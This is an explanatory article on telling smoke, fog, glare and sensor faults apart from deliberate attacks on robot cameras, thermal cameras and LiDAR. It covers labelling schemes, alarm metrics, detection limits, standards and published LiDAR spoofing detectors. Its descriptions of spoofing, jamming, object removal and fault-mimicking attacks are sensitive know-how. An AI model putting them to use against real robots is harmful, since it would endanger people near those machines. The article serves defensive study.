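# Telling smoke, fog and glare from sensor attacks in robot perception, and what false attack alarms cost

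## How robot sensors fail and how they are attacked

A mobile robot uses sensors to steer. A camera records visible light, a thermal camera records heat radiation, and a LiDAR (light detection and ranging) sensor measures distances with laser pulses. Suppose a robot with all three is carrying goods through a warehouse where smoke is spreading. Within a few seconds, its LiDAR stops receiving most of the pulses reflected from the aisle ahead. Smoke alone would explain the loss, but so would a person pointing a laser at the sensor, and both could be happening at once. Slowing down until the air clears is a sensible response to smoke, but if someone is interfering, the site's security staff need to know and the robot may have to disregard subsequent LiDAR data.

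*Sensor degradation* is unintended loss or distortion of sensor data from weather, smoke, light, dirt, heat or wear. A *sensor attack* is deliberate interference with what a sensor measures, through light, heat, electromagnetic signals or objects placed in the scene. Mukherjee, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) reproduced the smoke half of the warehouse case in *When LiDAR Fades, Radar Takes Over*, driving a real ground robot through tunnels filled with dense artificial smoke. On one route, the lidar scans steadily worsened until the position the software computed from them was kilometres off. On another, the scans stopped arriving.

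### What the three sensors measure

A camera passively collects the light that comes through its lens. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026), a review of faults in outward-looking sensors, describes how the light passes through a colour filter to the image sensor, whose pixels turn it into electrical signals, which a processor uses to compute the finished picture. The picture contains no distances, so software has to estimate them from geometry. Smoke and fog scatter light between the object and the lens, which lowers contrast and makes edges fade. Glare affects the pixels themselves. *SoK: Understanding the Fundamentals and Implications of Sensor Out-of-band Vulnerabilities* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explains that an optical sensor works only within a certain range of brightness, and above that range its output stays at its maximum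 however much stronger the light becomes. Both a low sun and a handheld lamp can push pixels to that maximum.

A thermal camera is passive too, but it works at wavelengths of roughly 8 to 14 micrometres, far longer than those of visible light. Every object gives off radiation in this band, and warmer objects give off more. In the common uncooled type, the incoming radiation warms each pixel slightly, which changes the pixel's electrical resistance, and the electronics convert the resistance into a temperature. Surfaces also reflect heat radiation from their surroundings, so a reading is not always the temperature of the thing in view. *SmokeSeer* (2025), a method for reconstructing scenes from smoke-filled footage, uses thermal images because smoke particles scatter very little radiation at these wavelengths, so a thermal camera often gives a clear view where a colour camera gives none. The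 thermal camera loses this advantage very close to a fire, where the smoke is hot enough to show up as a heat source itself.

A LiDAR supplies its own light. It sends out a pulse of near-infrared laser light in a known direction and times the echo. Li and Ibanez-Guzman (2020), in *Lidar for Autonomous Driving*, give the distance as

r = c·Δt / (2n)

where c is the speed of light, Δt the time between pulse and echo, and n the refractive index of the medium, about 1 for air. An echo after 100 nanoseconds therefore puts the object 15 metres away. The scanner repeats the measurement in many directions, and the result is a point cloud, a set of points in three dimensions, each with a brightness value. How much power comes back depends on

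P = E · (c·η·A / 2r²) · β · T

with E the energy of the pulse, η the efficiency of the system, A the area of the receiver, β the reflectance of the target, and T the loss on the way through the air. Smoke and fog act on T. Because power also falls with the square of the distance, an object at 40 metres returns a sixteenth of what it would at 10 metres, and distant objects have the least to lose before they vanish. The particles also send some light straight back. *Ranging Performance Analysis in Automotive DToF Lidars* (2025) notes that a LiDAR can range translucent volumes as well as solid surfaces, so a thick cloud may appear in the data as an object. Strong sunlight and the beams of other LiDARs can interfere with the echo as well.

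Zhang, Carballo and colleagues (2021) rated these effects from 0 (negligible) to 5 (false detections or outright failure) in *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions*. A rating of 3 means perception errors up to 30% of the time, and 4 means between 30% and 50%. The table includes radar, which measures distance with radio waves, because robots often switch to it in thick smoke or fog.

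| Sensor | Dense smoke or mist | Fog | Strong light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Thermal camera | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| LiDAR | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Radar | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The ratings are summary judgements of hardware that is now several years old, but later work supports those for LiDAR and radar. *4D mmWave Radar for Sensing Enhancement in Adverse Environments* (2025), a survey, still puts LiDAR first among the sensors that fog and smoke affect. In *AF-RLIO* (2025), a wheeled robot crossed an outdoor area among smoke generators. A positioning method that used LiDAR and motion sensors failed at once, with an error of 12.8 metres, compared with 0.55 metres for a method that added radar. The LiDAR data recovered as the smoke thinned. *LiDAR Teach, Radar Repeat* (2026) found the same contrast between LiDAR and radar in a smoke-filled area 20 metres square, and *Resilient Decentralized Radar-LiDAR-Inertial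 Odometry in Challenging Subterranean Environments* (2026) found that LiDAR maps of a tunnel worsened from clear air to light smoke and then to dense smoke. The thermal camera's rating of 3 for smoke fits less well with *SmokeSeer*, perhaps partly because the column combines smoke and mist.

### Spoofing, jamming and the range of attacks

Attackers disturb a sensor's measurements in two broad ways. *Jamming* drowns out the true measurements, for instance with noise or with light too strong for the sensor. Jamming a camera is called *blinding*. *Spoofing* makes the sensor deliver something false that looks legitimate, such as an obstacle that is not there. Xiao and colleagues make the same distinction, between denial of service and measurement spoofing. They also point out that the attacker can use a different kind of signal from the one the sensor is built to measure. Sound at the right frequency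 can shake the tiny moving parts of a motion sensor, and wires inside a device can pick up radio signals as an antenna would.

*SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) is the widest inventory of such attacks, surveying 121 papers on self-driving cars, ground robots and drones. Researchers have attacked cameras with printed patches, projected images, infrared light, lasers, and sound that disturbs the image stabiliser. They have attacked LiDARs with laser pulses timed to pass for echoes, electromagnetic interference, and objects with misleading shapes or reflective surfaces. The survey also covers radar, satellite positioning and motion sensors, but not thermal cameras. Those are targets too, and *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (2026) surveys thermal attacks on autonomous vehicles.

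For the warehouse robot, the most important of these attacks is object removal. An attacker spoofing a LiDAR can add false points, but can also overwrite or mask genuine returns so that a real object disappears from the point cloud. Smoke, jamming and some kinds of spoofing can all thin out a scan, so counting the missing points is not enough to identify the cause.

### From sensor data to motion

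A bad scan passes through several stages of software before it can cause a bad manoeuvre. Detection software picks out objects in the images and point clouds. Tracking software links the detections from one moment to the next, prediction software estimates where moving objects will go, a planner chooses a path, and a controller turns the path into steering and braking. Many robots also fuse their sensors, combining data from several into one estimate.

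Zhang, Luo and colleagues followed attacks along this chain and found that an error in one sensor often does not affect the robot's motion. An object missing from the LiDAR data may still be in the camera image, and fusion then restores it. Healthy sensors occasionally produce *transient faults*, short runs of wrong readings, so tracking software tolerates brief errors, and an attacker must keep up the deception over many consecutive frames. A phantom obstacle also has to appear close to the vehicle to force hard braking, but LiDAR spoofing is hardest at close range because a real object there would return a dense cluster of points.

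The survey's finding rests on a manual analysis of each attack, in which two experts drew and compared diagrams of how the error would spread. Few experiments have tested this analysis. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or positioning in the survey's inventory, researchers had tested only 4 against a system that fuses sensors. Later processing stages can also enlarge an error. For example, prediction software may extend the path of a phantom vehicle at medium distance until it crosses the robot's own path, which makes the planner brake. In one of the survey's experiments, on recorded driving data, delaying the LiDAR stream by one second was enough to make a fused detector miss a vehicle 10 metres ahead. The survey also leaves out systems in which a single neural network turns sensor data into driving commands, so its finding may not apply to them.

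In the warehouse, the robot drives into whatever the smoke conceals if its planner treats missing returns as free space. Treating them as unknown makes the robot stop, but then anyone who can remove returns from the scan can stop it.

### Is the data bad, which sensor is bad, and did someone cause it?

People who discuss sensor problems often treat these three questions as one, although a system can answer one without answering the others. *Attribution* means answering the last question, which is whether an already detected sensor problem comes from degradation, a fault or an attack.

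The monitor that Mukherjee and colleagues built for their tunnel robot shows that a robot can respond to degraded LiDAR without identifying the cause. For each scan, the monitor computes twelve numbers, including the count of returns, how densely they fill the space, their brightness, the age of the scan, and the gap between the positions computed from LiDAR and from radar. A neural network, trained only on smoke-free runs, reconstructs sequences of 100 scans. When its average error rises above the 99th percentile of the errors on healthy data, the monitor marks the LiDAR as degraded. It does the same when no new scan has arrived for 1.5 seconds. The monitor outputs only "reliable" or "degraded", and when the output is "degraded", the robot takes its position from radar instead. This switch is a *fallback*, the general term for what a robot does when it treats a sensor as unreliable, such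 as slowing down, using other sensors, stopping or calling a person.

It worked well in the one smoke run where the scans faded gradually. The robot switched to radar after 78 seconds, 52 seconds before the scans became too old to use. But a laser attack that erased returns would shift many of the same twelve numbers and could well produce the same bit. This hardly matters for tracking the robot's position, because radar is the better choice in both cases unless the attacker is also interfering with the radar. Most degradation monitors stop at the first two questions, probably because their builders want the robot to keep moving and knowing the cause would not change what it does next.

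Possenti and colleagues observe that fusion methods can mask degradation without identifying the faulty sensor or the mechanism behind the fault. They want diagnosis to go further, and they sort sensor faults by root cause into five categories: hardware, environmental, calibration, software, and combinations of these. They have no category for deliberate interference. Their toolkit can inject 94 kinds of fault into recorded camera, LiDAR and radar data, but training an attack detector would also require examples of attacks from another source. They reasonably classify interference from other vehicles' LiDARs as environmental, although it too consists of stray laser light entering the receiver. Such interference may be a *hard benign case*, the term the following sections use for an attack-free situation whose data resemble an attack.

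Identifying the cause of a sensor deviation can be much harder than detecting it, as a simulation from another industry illustrates. *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Abed, 2026) simulated an oilfield's pressure, temperature and flow sensors and trained a classifier to separate faults, weather and attacks. At the main simulated site, the system raised an alarm in every attack, after a median of 1.7 hours. It named the cause correctly in only 42% of the attacks at the moment of the alarm, and in 73% six hours later, as early evidence of an attack looked like a fault. These percentages are a poor guide to robot performance, because some simulated faults and attacks were deliberately given nearly identical statistics, and a robot in a smoky aisle can't wait six hours for a diagnosis. However, the gap between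 detecting an attack and identifying it as one is likely to apply to robots too.

### Counting right and wrong alarms

A detector that does attempt attribution raises an *attack alarm* to signal that an attack is under way. A *false attack alarm* is one raised when there is no attack. Suppose a robot undergoes 10 attacks, and its detector catches 8 of them but also raises 32 false attack alarms. *Recall* is the share of real attacks that raise an alarm, which here is 8 out of 10, or 80%. *Precision* is the share of alarms that are real attacks, which here is 8 out of 40, or 20%. A guard who responds to every alarm will therefore find no attack four times out of five. A brochure that quoted only the detector's recall would be accurate but would leave out these false alarms.

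Two further measures require a count of all the moments the detector judged. Suppose it judged 1,000 separate moments, 10 with an attack and 990 without. The *base rate*, the share of all judged moments that contain an attack, is then 1%. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of attack-free moments in which the detector raises an alarm, here 32 out of 990, or about 3.2%. Some authors count attack-free hours instead, which changes the rate a great deal. If the 990 moments were spread over 99 hours, ten to the hour, and no two false attack alarms fell in the same hour, the rate would be 32 hours out of 99, or about 32%. A false-alarm rate is therefore nearly meaningless without its unit. Even with the unit, it does not determine precision, which also depends on how rare attacks are.

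## Deciding what counts as an attack

To compute a detector's recall or false-alarm rate, someone first has to decide, for every recorded moment, whether an attack was under way. The builder therefore needs a labelling scheme before collecting any data. The labels describe what really happened, and the person who assigns them may use evidence the detector never receives, such as security video or the test operator's notes. Two teams that label the same smoke-filled run differently will publish different recall figures for the same detector.

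### Six labels and the evidence for each

| Label | What happened | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | The sensor works and nothing distorts its data | Readings agree with other sensors and with the known surroundings |
| Degraded by environment | Weather, smoke, light, dirt or another machine's emissions distort the data, and nobody intended this | An independent sign of the cause, such as a smoke detector, a weather record or a dirty window |
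| Faulty hardware | The sensor, its calibration or its built-in software works wrongly | The problem follows the unit into clean surroundings and ends after repair |
| Attacked | Someone deliberately interferes with what the sensor measures | A trace that no known benign cause leaves, a device, a witness, or the log of a staged attack |
| Attacked while degraded | An attack and a benign cause act together | Separate evidence for each |
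| Unknown | The data are bad and the evidence does not settle why | A record of the causes already ruled out |

Wear counts as degradation in the broad sense, but it goes under faulty hardware here because the cure is a repair.

For the benign labels, a builder can start from the root-cause taxonomy of Possenti and colleagues. Its environmental faults become "degraded by environment", and its hardware, calibration and software faults become "faulty hardware". Its combined faults, such as a worn scanning mechanism in fog, need both labels. The same physical influence can fall into two categories. Heat, for example, causes a hardware fault when it deforms a sensor's housing and a calibration fault when it slowly shifts the sensor's settings.

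The taxonomy also lists each fault's symptoms, but they are a poor guide to the cause. An ageing laser diode and fog both shorten a LiDAR's range. Wet asphalt absorbs the pulses and leaves holes where the ground should be. Airborne dust and a failing photodetector both add points where there is no object. In radar, reflective surroundings can produce ghost targets. A missing or extra object therefore doesn't prove an attack. Duration gives a weak clue, since hardware faults tend to persist or get worse while many environmental ones pass.

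The taxonomy leaves out thermal cameras, so the builder has to write those entries from scratch. Under hardware, it lists the permanent damage that strong outside light, such as a LiDAR's laser, can do to a camera's pixels. A person aiming a laser at the lens could leave similar marks.

The scheme also needs a rule for which attacks count as sensor attacks. *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (2026), a survey of attacks on self-driving cars, sorts them by whether they interfere with the raw sensor input, the processing software or the fusion of several sensors. Only interference with the input is a sensor attack. If someone has poisoned the object detector's training data, the robot may behave terribly, but the right sensor label is "clear" because its camera measures everything correctly.

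Teams are most tempted to drop the label "unknown", which can make a detector look better than it is. Suppose a detector caught 8 of 10 confirmed attacks but raised no alarm during 5 other unexplained incidents. Its recall is 80% if none of the 5 was an attack and 53% if all of them were, and an honest evaluation gives both figures.

### Hard cases

A fire, a fire drill and a saboteur with a smoke machine can all fill an aisle with similar particles, which scatter LiDAR pulses in similar ways. The label depends on whether someone intended to interfere with the sensor. The drill's organiser wanted smoke but didn't intend to blind robots, so the drill counts as degradation. The saboteur's smoke is an attack, if smoke counts as an object placed in the scene. Testers can't tell from the scan which of these happened, but they might be able to from a drill schedule, video of the saboteur, or a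 record showing that smoke appears only when a robot with valuable cargo passes. They should list attacks like the saboteur's separately, because no improvement to a LiDAR-only detector would catch them.

Similarly, mud thrown by a bystander and mud splashed up by a wheel can leave the same blind spot on a lens. The camera's last good frames may show the cause, such as an arm or a passing truck. If they don't, "unknown" will do as the final label unless the problem keeps happening, because the lens needs cleaning either way.

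Accidental interference from another vehicle's LiDAR gets the label "degraded by environment". The best evidence for this label is a record showing that the other vehicle was in view while the noise lasted. A warehouse operator who owns all the robots can check the fleet's logs, but such records are rarely available on a public road.

A sensor reading can be accurate even during an attack. When a thermal camera detects a hot exhaust beside the road, the reading is correct, and the label is "clear" even if the detection software mistakes the exhaust for a person. If someone plants a heater there to cause that mistake, the reading is just as accurate, but this is by definition a sensor attack.

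In several of these cases, only the guard needs to know whether it was an attack, and the guard can often wait an hour for the video if the robot has saved its data.

### What industrial plants learned about attacks and faults

Operators of water works and steel mills met this problem before robot builders did. For their opinion paper *Revisiting Anomaly Detection in ICS*, Ahmed, Prakash and Zhou (2020) interviewed 19 researchers and plant engineers, and 18 of them had no method for telling an attack from a fault. Mistaking a fault for an attack can shut down a plant for hours, while an attack mistaken for a fault goes to the maintenance team and the damage continues. In one example from a water-distribution testbed, a statistical detector could not tell a deliberate leak from a leak-like fault by their pressure readings. The interviews were few and are now six years old, but the 2026 oilfield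 simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues suggests that the difficulty remains.

Ahmed and colleagues proposed ten directions for research, and some suit robots better than others:

- **Network traffic.** An intruder who alters readings on their way through a plant's network leaves traces in the traffic. The same check would protect the cable between a robot's LiDAR and its computer, but a laser or a smoke machine acts before the data reach the cable.
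- **Timing.** The paper's hypothesis is that faults are abrupt and brief while attackers stay longer to do real damage. For robots this is close to backwards. Fog builds slowly and can last all morning, whereas a few seconds of interference at a crossing may be enough for an attacker.
- **Linked failures.** If a tank's inlet valve fails, the flow reading changes as well, but a failed flow sensor leaves the valve alone. This idea transfers well. Smoke thick enough to empty a LiDAR scan should also wash out the camera image, so an empty scan beside a sharp image needs another explanation, such as a fault or an attack.
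- **Known faults.** Engineers can produce fault data in advance even though they cannot foresee every attack. Toolkits that inject faults into recorded data, like that of Possenti and colleagues, now make this easier.

### Roy and Dey's criterion

Roy and Dey (2023), in *On Distinguishability of Anomalies as Physical Faults or Actuation Cyberattacks*, turned the question into geometry. They studied actuation attacks, in which someone tampers with the commands sent to motors or valves. Their system obeys

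ẋ = Ax + Bu + η

where x is the state of the system, ẋ its rate of change, u the command and η an unknown disturbance. The matrix A describes how the system behaves by itself, and B describes how commands affect it. An attacker can act only through the command channel, so an attack α produces η = Bα. A fault f enters by its own route, described by a matrix E, and produces η = Ef. Engineers can obtain E by studying how the parts fail.

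A filter runs a model alongside the real system and estimates η from the corrections that keep the two together. Roy and Dey then compute

M(η) = (distance from η to the nearest possible attack) − (distance from η to the nearest possible fault)

A negative M means an attack and a positive M means a fault. If M is zero, the criterion cannot decide.

In their simulated example, B is (3, 2) and E is (2, 5), so all possible attacks lie on one line through the origin and all faults on another. The disturbance (2, 5) lies on the fault line and 3.05 from the attack line, so M is +3.05. For (3, 2), M is −2.04. They simulated one fault and one attack, and the criterion identified both correctly once the filter had settled. But during the first 0.2 seconds of the fault, M was zero or negative, so a system that acted at once could have raised a false attack alarm.

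Roy and Dey also describe fault-mimicking attacks, in which the attacker chooses α to match a fault's effect as closely as possible. These attacks are indistinguishable from faults only where the attack and fault spaces overlap, although the corollary treats all such attacks as indistinguishable. In their example, the two spaces are lines that meet only at zero. The closest imitation of the fault (2, 5) is roughly (3.7, 2.5), which gives an M of about −2.5, so the criterion still identifies an attack.

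The criterion does not transfer to perception. It assumes that the sensor readings are genuine, which is in doubt when a LiDAR goes blank. It also assumes that faults and attacks never coincide, which would rule out the label "attacked while degraded". And it needs a matrix for each cause's effect, which nobody has for what fog does to a camera image. The procedure is still useful, because it describes what each cause can produce and checks for overlap before a detector is built. Scans and images vary randomly, so the overlap is between probability distributions.

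### Why separation has a limit

*Total variation distance* measures how far apart two distributions are. Any yes-or-no question about the data, such as whether a scan has lost more than 40% of its returns, has one rate of yes answers with an attack and one without. The distance is the largest gap between those two rates over all possible questions. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024) gives the formal definition. The distance is 0 if attack data and benign data follow the same distribution, and 1 if they never overlap.

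A detector also answers a yes-or-no question about the data: alarm or no alarm. Its own gap therefore cannot exceed the largest one, which gives

recall − false-alarm rate ≤ total variation distance

with the false-alarm rate counted per attack-free moment. Suppose the distance is 0.3 and the site tolerates a false-alarm rate of 0.001, or one attack-free moment in a thousand. Recall is then at most 0.301, or 30.1%, however clever the detector. Loosening the tolerance is not an easy way out, because a detector that judges ten moments a second already raises a false attack alarm every 100 seconds on average at that rate.

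Real detectors can fall far below this ceiling. *Information-Theoretic Thresholds for Planted Dense Cycles* (2024) restates the classical result that, for the best possible test, the share of missed attacks and the false-alarm rate add up to 1 minus the distance, here 0.7. But that test may need a false-alarm rate much higher than the site accepts. Suppose the detector uses a single number that follows a bell curve for both benign and attacked data, with equal widths and centres 0.77 standard deviations apart. The distance is again 0.3, but a threshold with a false-alarm rate of 0.001 catches only about 1% of attacks. At the same distance, recall comes close to 30% if about three attacks in ten leave a distinctive trace that benign data almost never contain.

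The choice of benign data also matters. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) shows this for software that tries to spot machine-written essays. If a university requires a false-positive rate below 1% for every student, the student whose writing is closest to the machine's limits how many machine-written essays the software can catch. If the distance between that student's writing and the machine's is 0.05, the software catches at most 6% of them. Fog or smoke may limit a robot's attack detector in the same way. Suppose fog fills 1% of attack-free moments and an attack looks exactly like fog. A detector that raises an alarm whenever it meets fog will catch every such attack with an average false-alarm rate of only 1%, but its false-alarm rate in fog is 100%. A builder should therefore ask for the false-alarm rate in each condition separately.

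*Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026), a study of monitors for software agents, points out that the bound applies only to the evidence the detector receives. Retraining a neural network on the same scans cannot raise the bound, but adding a radar feed or a signal from the fire panel can. *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists the usual sources of extra evidence, each of which has a weakness. A duplicate sensor of the same type helps little against an attacker who knows that type, messages from other vehicles only help when those vehicles are in range, and combining different sensor types still works poorly when someone attacks several at once.

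### Does imitating fog make an attack harmless?

An attacker can reduce an attack's distance from fog by imitating fog, for instance by thinning out far returns before near ones. If the imitation is perfect, the distance is zero, and in foggy conditions the detector does no better than a random alarm. A hopeful reply is that a robot safe in fog is also safe against an attack that looks exactly like fog.

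This is largely right for attacks that only remove information. If the robot slows down and relies on radar whenever its LiDAR data thin out, it will do the same in fake fog. But the attacker still chooses when this happens, and may only want to stop the robot at the loading dock every afternoon. Real fog doesn't follow such a schedule, so an attack that can't be detected in any single scan may be visible in a month of logs.

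The reply fails for attacks that replace true information with false. Suppose an attacker deletes a pallet from the scan and fills the gap with a convincing floor and far wall. This is hard to do, but if it succeeds, the result looks like any scan of an empty aisle. The total variation distance is close to zero, and the robot drives into the pallet. That distance compares one set of data with another, but the harm depends on how well the data match the real scene. Only another source that still detects the pallet can reveal the mismatch.

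### How standards divide the work

Road-vehicle standards split these labels between safety and security. Possenti and colleagues place hardware, calibration and software faults under ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. They place environmental effects under ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), which deals with systems that fall short of their task although nothing is broken. It covers reasonably foreseeable misuse and fog that a working LiDAR cannot penetrate, but excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use. A second edition reached the working-draft stage in July 2026, and ISO's draft scope keeps both exclusions.

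Attacks fall under ISO/SAE 21434 and UN Regulation 155. ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), sets requirements for managing security risks from a vehicle's first concept to its scrapping. It covers mainly processes and prescribes no particular technology, so it sets no minimum recall for attack detectors. The first edition still applies. In *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434*, Krzeszewski (2025), who helps lead the group responsible for the standard, expected work on the next edition to start in 2026, take at least three years and leave the scope unchanged.

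*UN Regulation No. 155*, issued by the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (current consolidated text 2025), is binding in the countries that apply it. It requires manufacturers to equip their vehicles to detect and prevent cyberattacks and to provide data for analysing them afterwards. Its list of threats includes interference with sensors and manipulation of the information they collect, and its example is a magnet held near a gearbox sensor. The list includes no attack on a camera or LiDAR. The measure it pairs with sensor interference is to secure systems that have remote access, which would do little against a laser. The regulation also suggests comparing data from different sources, but as a remedy for falsified records such as mileage. Manufacturers must also assess "any other relevant risk", so they cannot ignore optical attacks just because the list omits them. According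 to the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs, the amendments under discussion in spring 2026 dealt mainly with converted vehicles, separately approved components and risks from fleet operators.

All four documents are for road vehicles, but the builder of a warehouse robot can borrow their division of labour between safety and security. The builder then needs to state which team handles deliberate smoke and thrown mud, because safety engineers may exclude them as deliberate acts and security engineers may exclude them as not "cyber". A sensible arrangement is to make the safety team responsible for how the robot behaves whenever its data are bad, whatever the cause, and the security team responsible for the evidence and the final label. The robot should save the raw data from before and during each incident, because the security team may need them weeks later to change a label from "unknown"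 to "attacked".

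## Checking a LiDAR: fog and smoke against false or jammed returns

A LiDAR scan contains some of the evidence needed to tell fog or smoke from an attack. Physical models predict fairly well how fog and smoke weaken echoes, so a scan that departs from the prediction needs another explanation. That explanation may not be an attack, because wet floors, spray and other robots' LiDARs also cause departures.

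### How fog, smoke and rain change a scan

In evenly thick fog, the share of a pulse that survives the trip to an object at range R and back is exp(−2αR). The power the LiDAR receives is therefore proportional to

exp(−2αR) / R²

where α is the extinction coefficient, roughly the share of light lost per metre, and the 2 accounts for the return trip. With α = 0.02 per metre and a wall 50 metres away, the fog leaves exp(−2), or 13.5%, of the power that would return in clear air. For a wall at 10 metres it leaves 67%. An object that the LiDAR can only just detect at 100 metres in clear air disappears beyond about 43 metres in this fog. Fog thus removes distant and dark objects first, dims the points that remain, and does so about equally in every direction.

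Fog droplets reflect some of the LiDAR's light straight back, producing false points, most of them within a few metres of the sensor. In the same fog, an object at 5 metres returns an echo about 600 times as strong as an equally reflective one at 50 metres. A factor of 100 comes from the square of the distance, and a factor of 6 from losing less light over the shorter path. Droplets at 5 metres can therefore match the echo of a wall at 50 metres while reflecting only a six-hundredth as much of the light that reaches them.

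When fog lies between a LiDAR and a wall, one pulse may produce two echoes, an early one from the fog and a later one from the wall. A LiDAR that keeps only the strongest echo may report the fog in one scan and the wall in the next. If it reports both, software can infer that the nearer object is translucent, because a solid obstacle would have hidden the wall.

Smoke follows the same law, but it drifts from a source, so α varies from place to place. A plume can remove the returns from one side of a scan and leave the other untouched, and its dense edge can look like a wall. Spray from a vehicle's wheels forms a cloud that travels with the vehicle. Dust is patchy too, and when it settles on the sensor's window it keeps blocking the same directions after the air has cleared.

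*Leveraging Adverse Weather for Enhanced LiDAR Spoofing in Autonomous Driving* (Capraru, Lupu and colleagues) uses the formula α = 0.01·r^0.6 for rain, where r is the rainfall in millimetres per hour. Heavy rain of 30 millimetres per hour then gives an α of 0.077, nearly four times that of the fog above. At that extinction a driver could see only about 50 metres, far less than in most heavy rain, so the formula probably overstates the extinction.

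Wet ground may affect a LiDAR more than the drops in the air. A thin film of water reflects the pulse onwards, like a mirror, instead of back to the sensor. *Rain-Reaper*, an earlier paper by the same group (Capraru, Lupu and colleagues), compared wet and dry roads in an area 10 metres wide and 30 metres long ahead of a vehicle. The wet road returned over 88% fewer ground points. A freshly mopped warehouse floor could have a similar effect.

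### Traces of an attack

An attacker can give a false object a convincing shape, but making it fit its surroundings is harder. A real object blocks the LiDAR's beams and leaves a shadow, an area without points, behind it. Behind a false object, the LiDAR often still records the floor or the far wall. A false object also tends to appear suddenly, while a real forklift would have been visible a moment earlier and a little farther away.

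Brightness can also reveal an attack. Sako, Sato and colleagues note in *Intensity-Aware Chosen Pattern Injection LiDAR Spoofing Attack* that injected points tend to be unnaturally bright compared with points from real objects. The "intensity-aware" attack in their title suggests that brightness won't remain a useful sign.

In a jamming attack, the attacker fires pulses at the LiDAR much faster than the LiDAR fires its own, so for each measurement the sensor usually records one of the attacker's pulses instead of the true echo. A sector of the scan fills with points at near-random distances, and the real objects in it disappear. The rest of the scan stays normal.

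Another robot's LiDAR can accidentally produce a mild version of this. It fires about as often as the LiDAR it disturbs, so it usually adds a few stray points, though several robots facing each other in an aisle could add many more. Manufacturers use two countermeasures. *Timing randomisation* varies the moment of each shot, which scatters stray pulses over different distances. *Pulse fingerprinting* marks each shot, for instance by sending two pulses with a varying gap, and the LiDAR accepts only echoes with the same gap. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues note in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* that manufacturers introduced both features to counter interference, not for security.

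| Trace | Fog, smoke or dust | Rain, spray or wet ground | Another LiDAR | False object | Jamming | Overlap of benign causes and attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far returns vanish before near ones | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly | Some |
| Weak false points close to the sensor | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Rarely | Sometimes | Large |
| Patches of ground without points | Sometimes | Yes | No | Sometimes | Yes | Large |
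| Object with points visible behind it | Sometimes | Sometimes | Rarely | Yes | No | Some |
| Object that appears without a history | Sometimes | Sometimes | Rarely | Yes | No | Some |
| Unusually bright points | No | Rarely | Sometimes | Often | Often | Some |
| Sector full of near-random points | No | No | Rarely, and sparser | No | Yes | Small |

Many of these entries are inferred from physics rather than from side-by-side tests. A dense puff of smoke, like a false object, appears suddenly and lets light pass through, but its points should be dimmer and less sharply placed than injected ones. Mirrors can also create phantom objects, and recognising those usually takes a second sensor.

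### Three older checks for false objects

The best-known detectors date from 2020 to 2023 and look for false objects, not jamming. They are old now, but they still serve as baselines for newer work.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, began with a weakness of object-detection software. A real car a few metres ahead returns about 2,000 points, but a half-hidden car returns far fewer, and the software learns to accept both. With about 60 false points, Sun and colleagues made three detection programs report a car 5 to 8 metres ahead in roughly 80% of attempts. Their defence, CARLO, tests in two steps whether a detected car blocks light as a real one would:

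1. CARLO takes the wedge of space that runs from the LiDAR through the box around the car and beyond. It divides the number of points behind the box by the number in the whole wedge. A very low share means a real car and a very high share a false one. This takes about 5 milliseconds per car.
2. If the share is in between, CARLO divides the box into cells 25 centimetres wide and calculates how many of them laser beams crossed without hitting anything. The body of a real car shields much of the box from the beams, while a false car consists mostly of demonstrably empty space. This takes about 100 milliseconds, so CARLO saves it for the doubtful cases.

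Sun and colleagues set CARLO's thresholds using 600 simulated attacks and training scans from KITTI, a public collection of driving data. They then added false cars to KITTI's 3,769 validation scans, where recall was about 95% and precision at least 99.5%. All the genuine cars that CARLO wrongly rejected were at least 40 metres away. Sun and colleagues did not report a false-alarm rate, and precision in a test full of attacks is a poor guide to precision at a site where attacks are rare.

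A second approach uses motion. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (You, Hau and Demetriou, 2021) describes a system called 3D-TC2. A neural network uses the previous 20 scans to predict an overhead map of the current scene, with each cell labelled as vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian, other object or background. Separate software detects objects in the current scan and draws a box around each one. 3D-TC2 lays these boxes over the predicted map and counts the cells of each class under each box. If a detected car covers mostly background cells, 3D-TC2 marks it as a possible attack, because the network did not predict a car there from the earlier scans.

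You et al. added one false object to each of 362 scans from ten driving scenes in nuScenes, another public collection. With the better of two object detectors for each type, 3D-TC2 caught 99% of the false cars that had fooled the detector, 95% of the cyclists and 57% of the pedestrians. These figures are recall in the usual sense; the paper's own "recall" also takes genuine objects into account. The paper reports no false-alarm rate for attack-free scans. The motion prediction matched less than 10% of the cells in genuine cyclists' boxes, so the majority rule would probably have flagged most genuine cyclists as well.

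Cho, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *ADoPT*, dispensed with object-detection software, because its boxes often fit badly around small or distant objects. Their method compares the points themselves:

1. Estimate how each point moved between recent scans, while forcing neighbouring points to move together. Without this constraint, false points pull the estimate off course.
2. Use these movements to carry the points of the last ten scans forward to the present.
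3. Merge them with the new scan and group nearby points into clusters.
4. Delete every cluster that contains an old point, since something was already there. If enough new points remain, raise an alarm.

Cho and colleagues ran all three methods on nuScenes data. The false objects had up to 200 points in one test and up to 64 in the other, which had 355 attacked scans. The false-alarm rate is the share of attack-free scans that a method wrongly flagged as attacked.

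| Measure | CARLO | 3D-TC2 (PointPillars detector) | ADoPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate, dense test | 47.2% | 20.7% | 4.5% |
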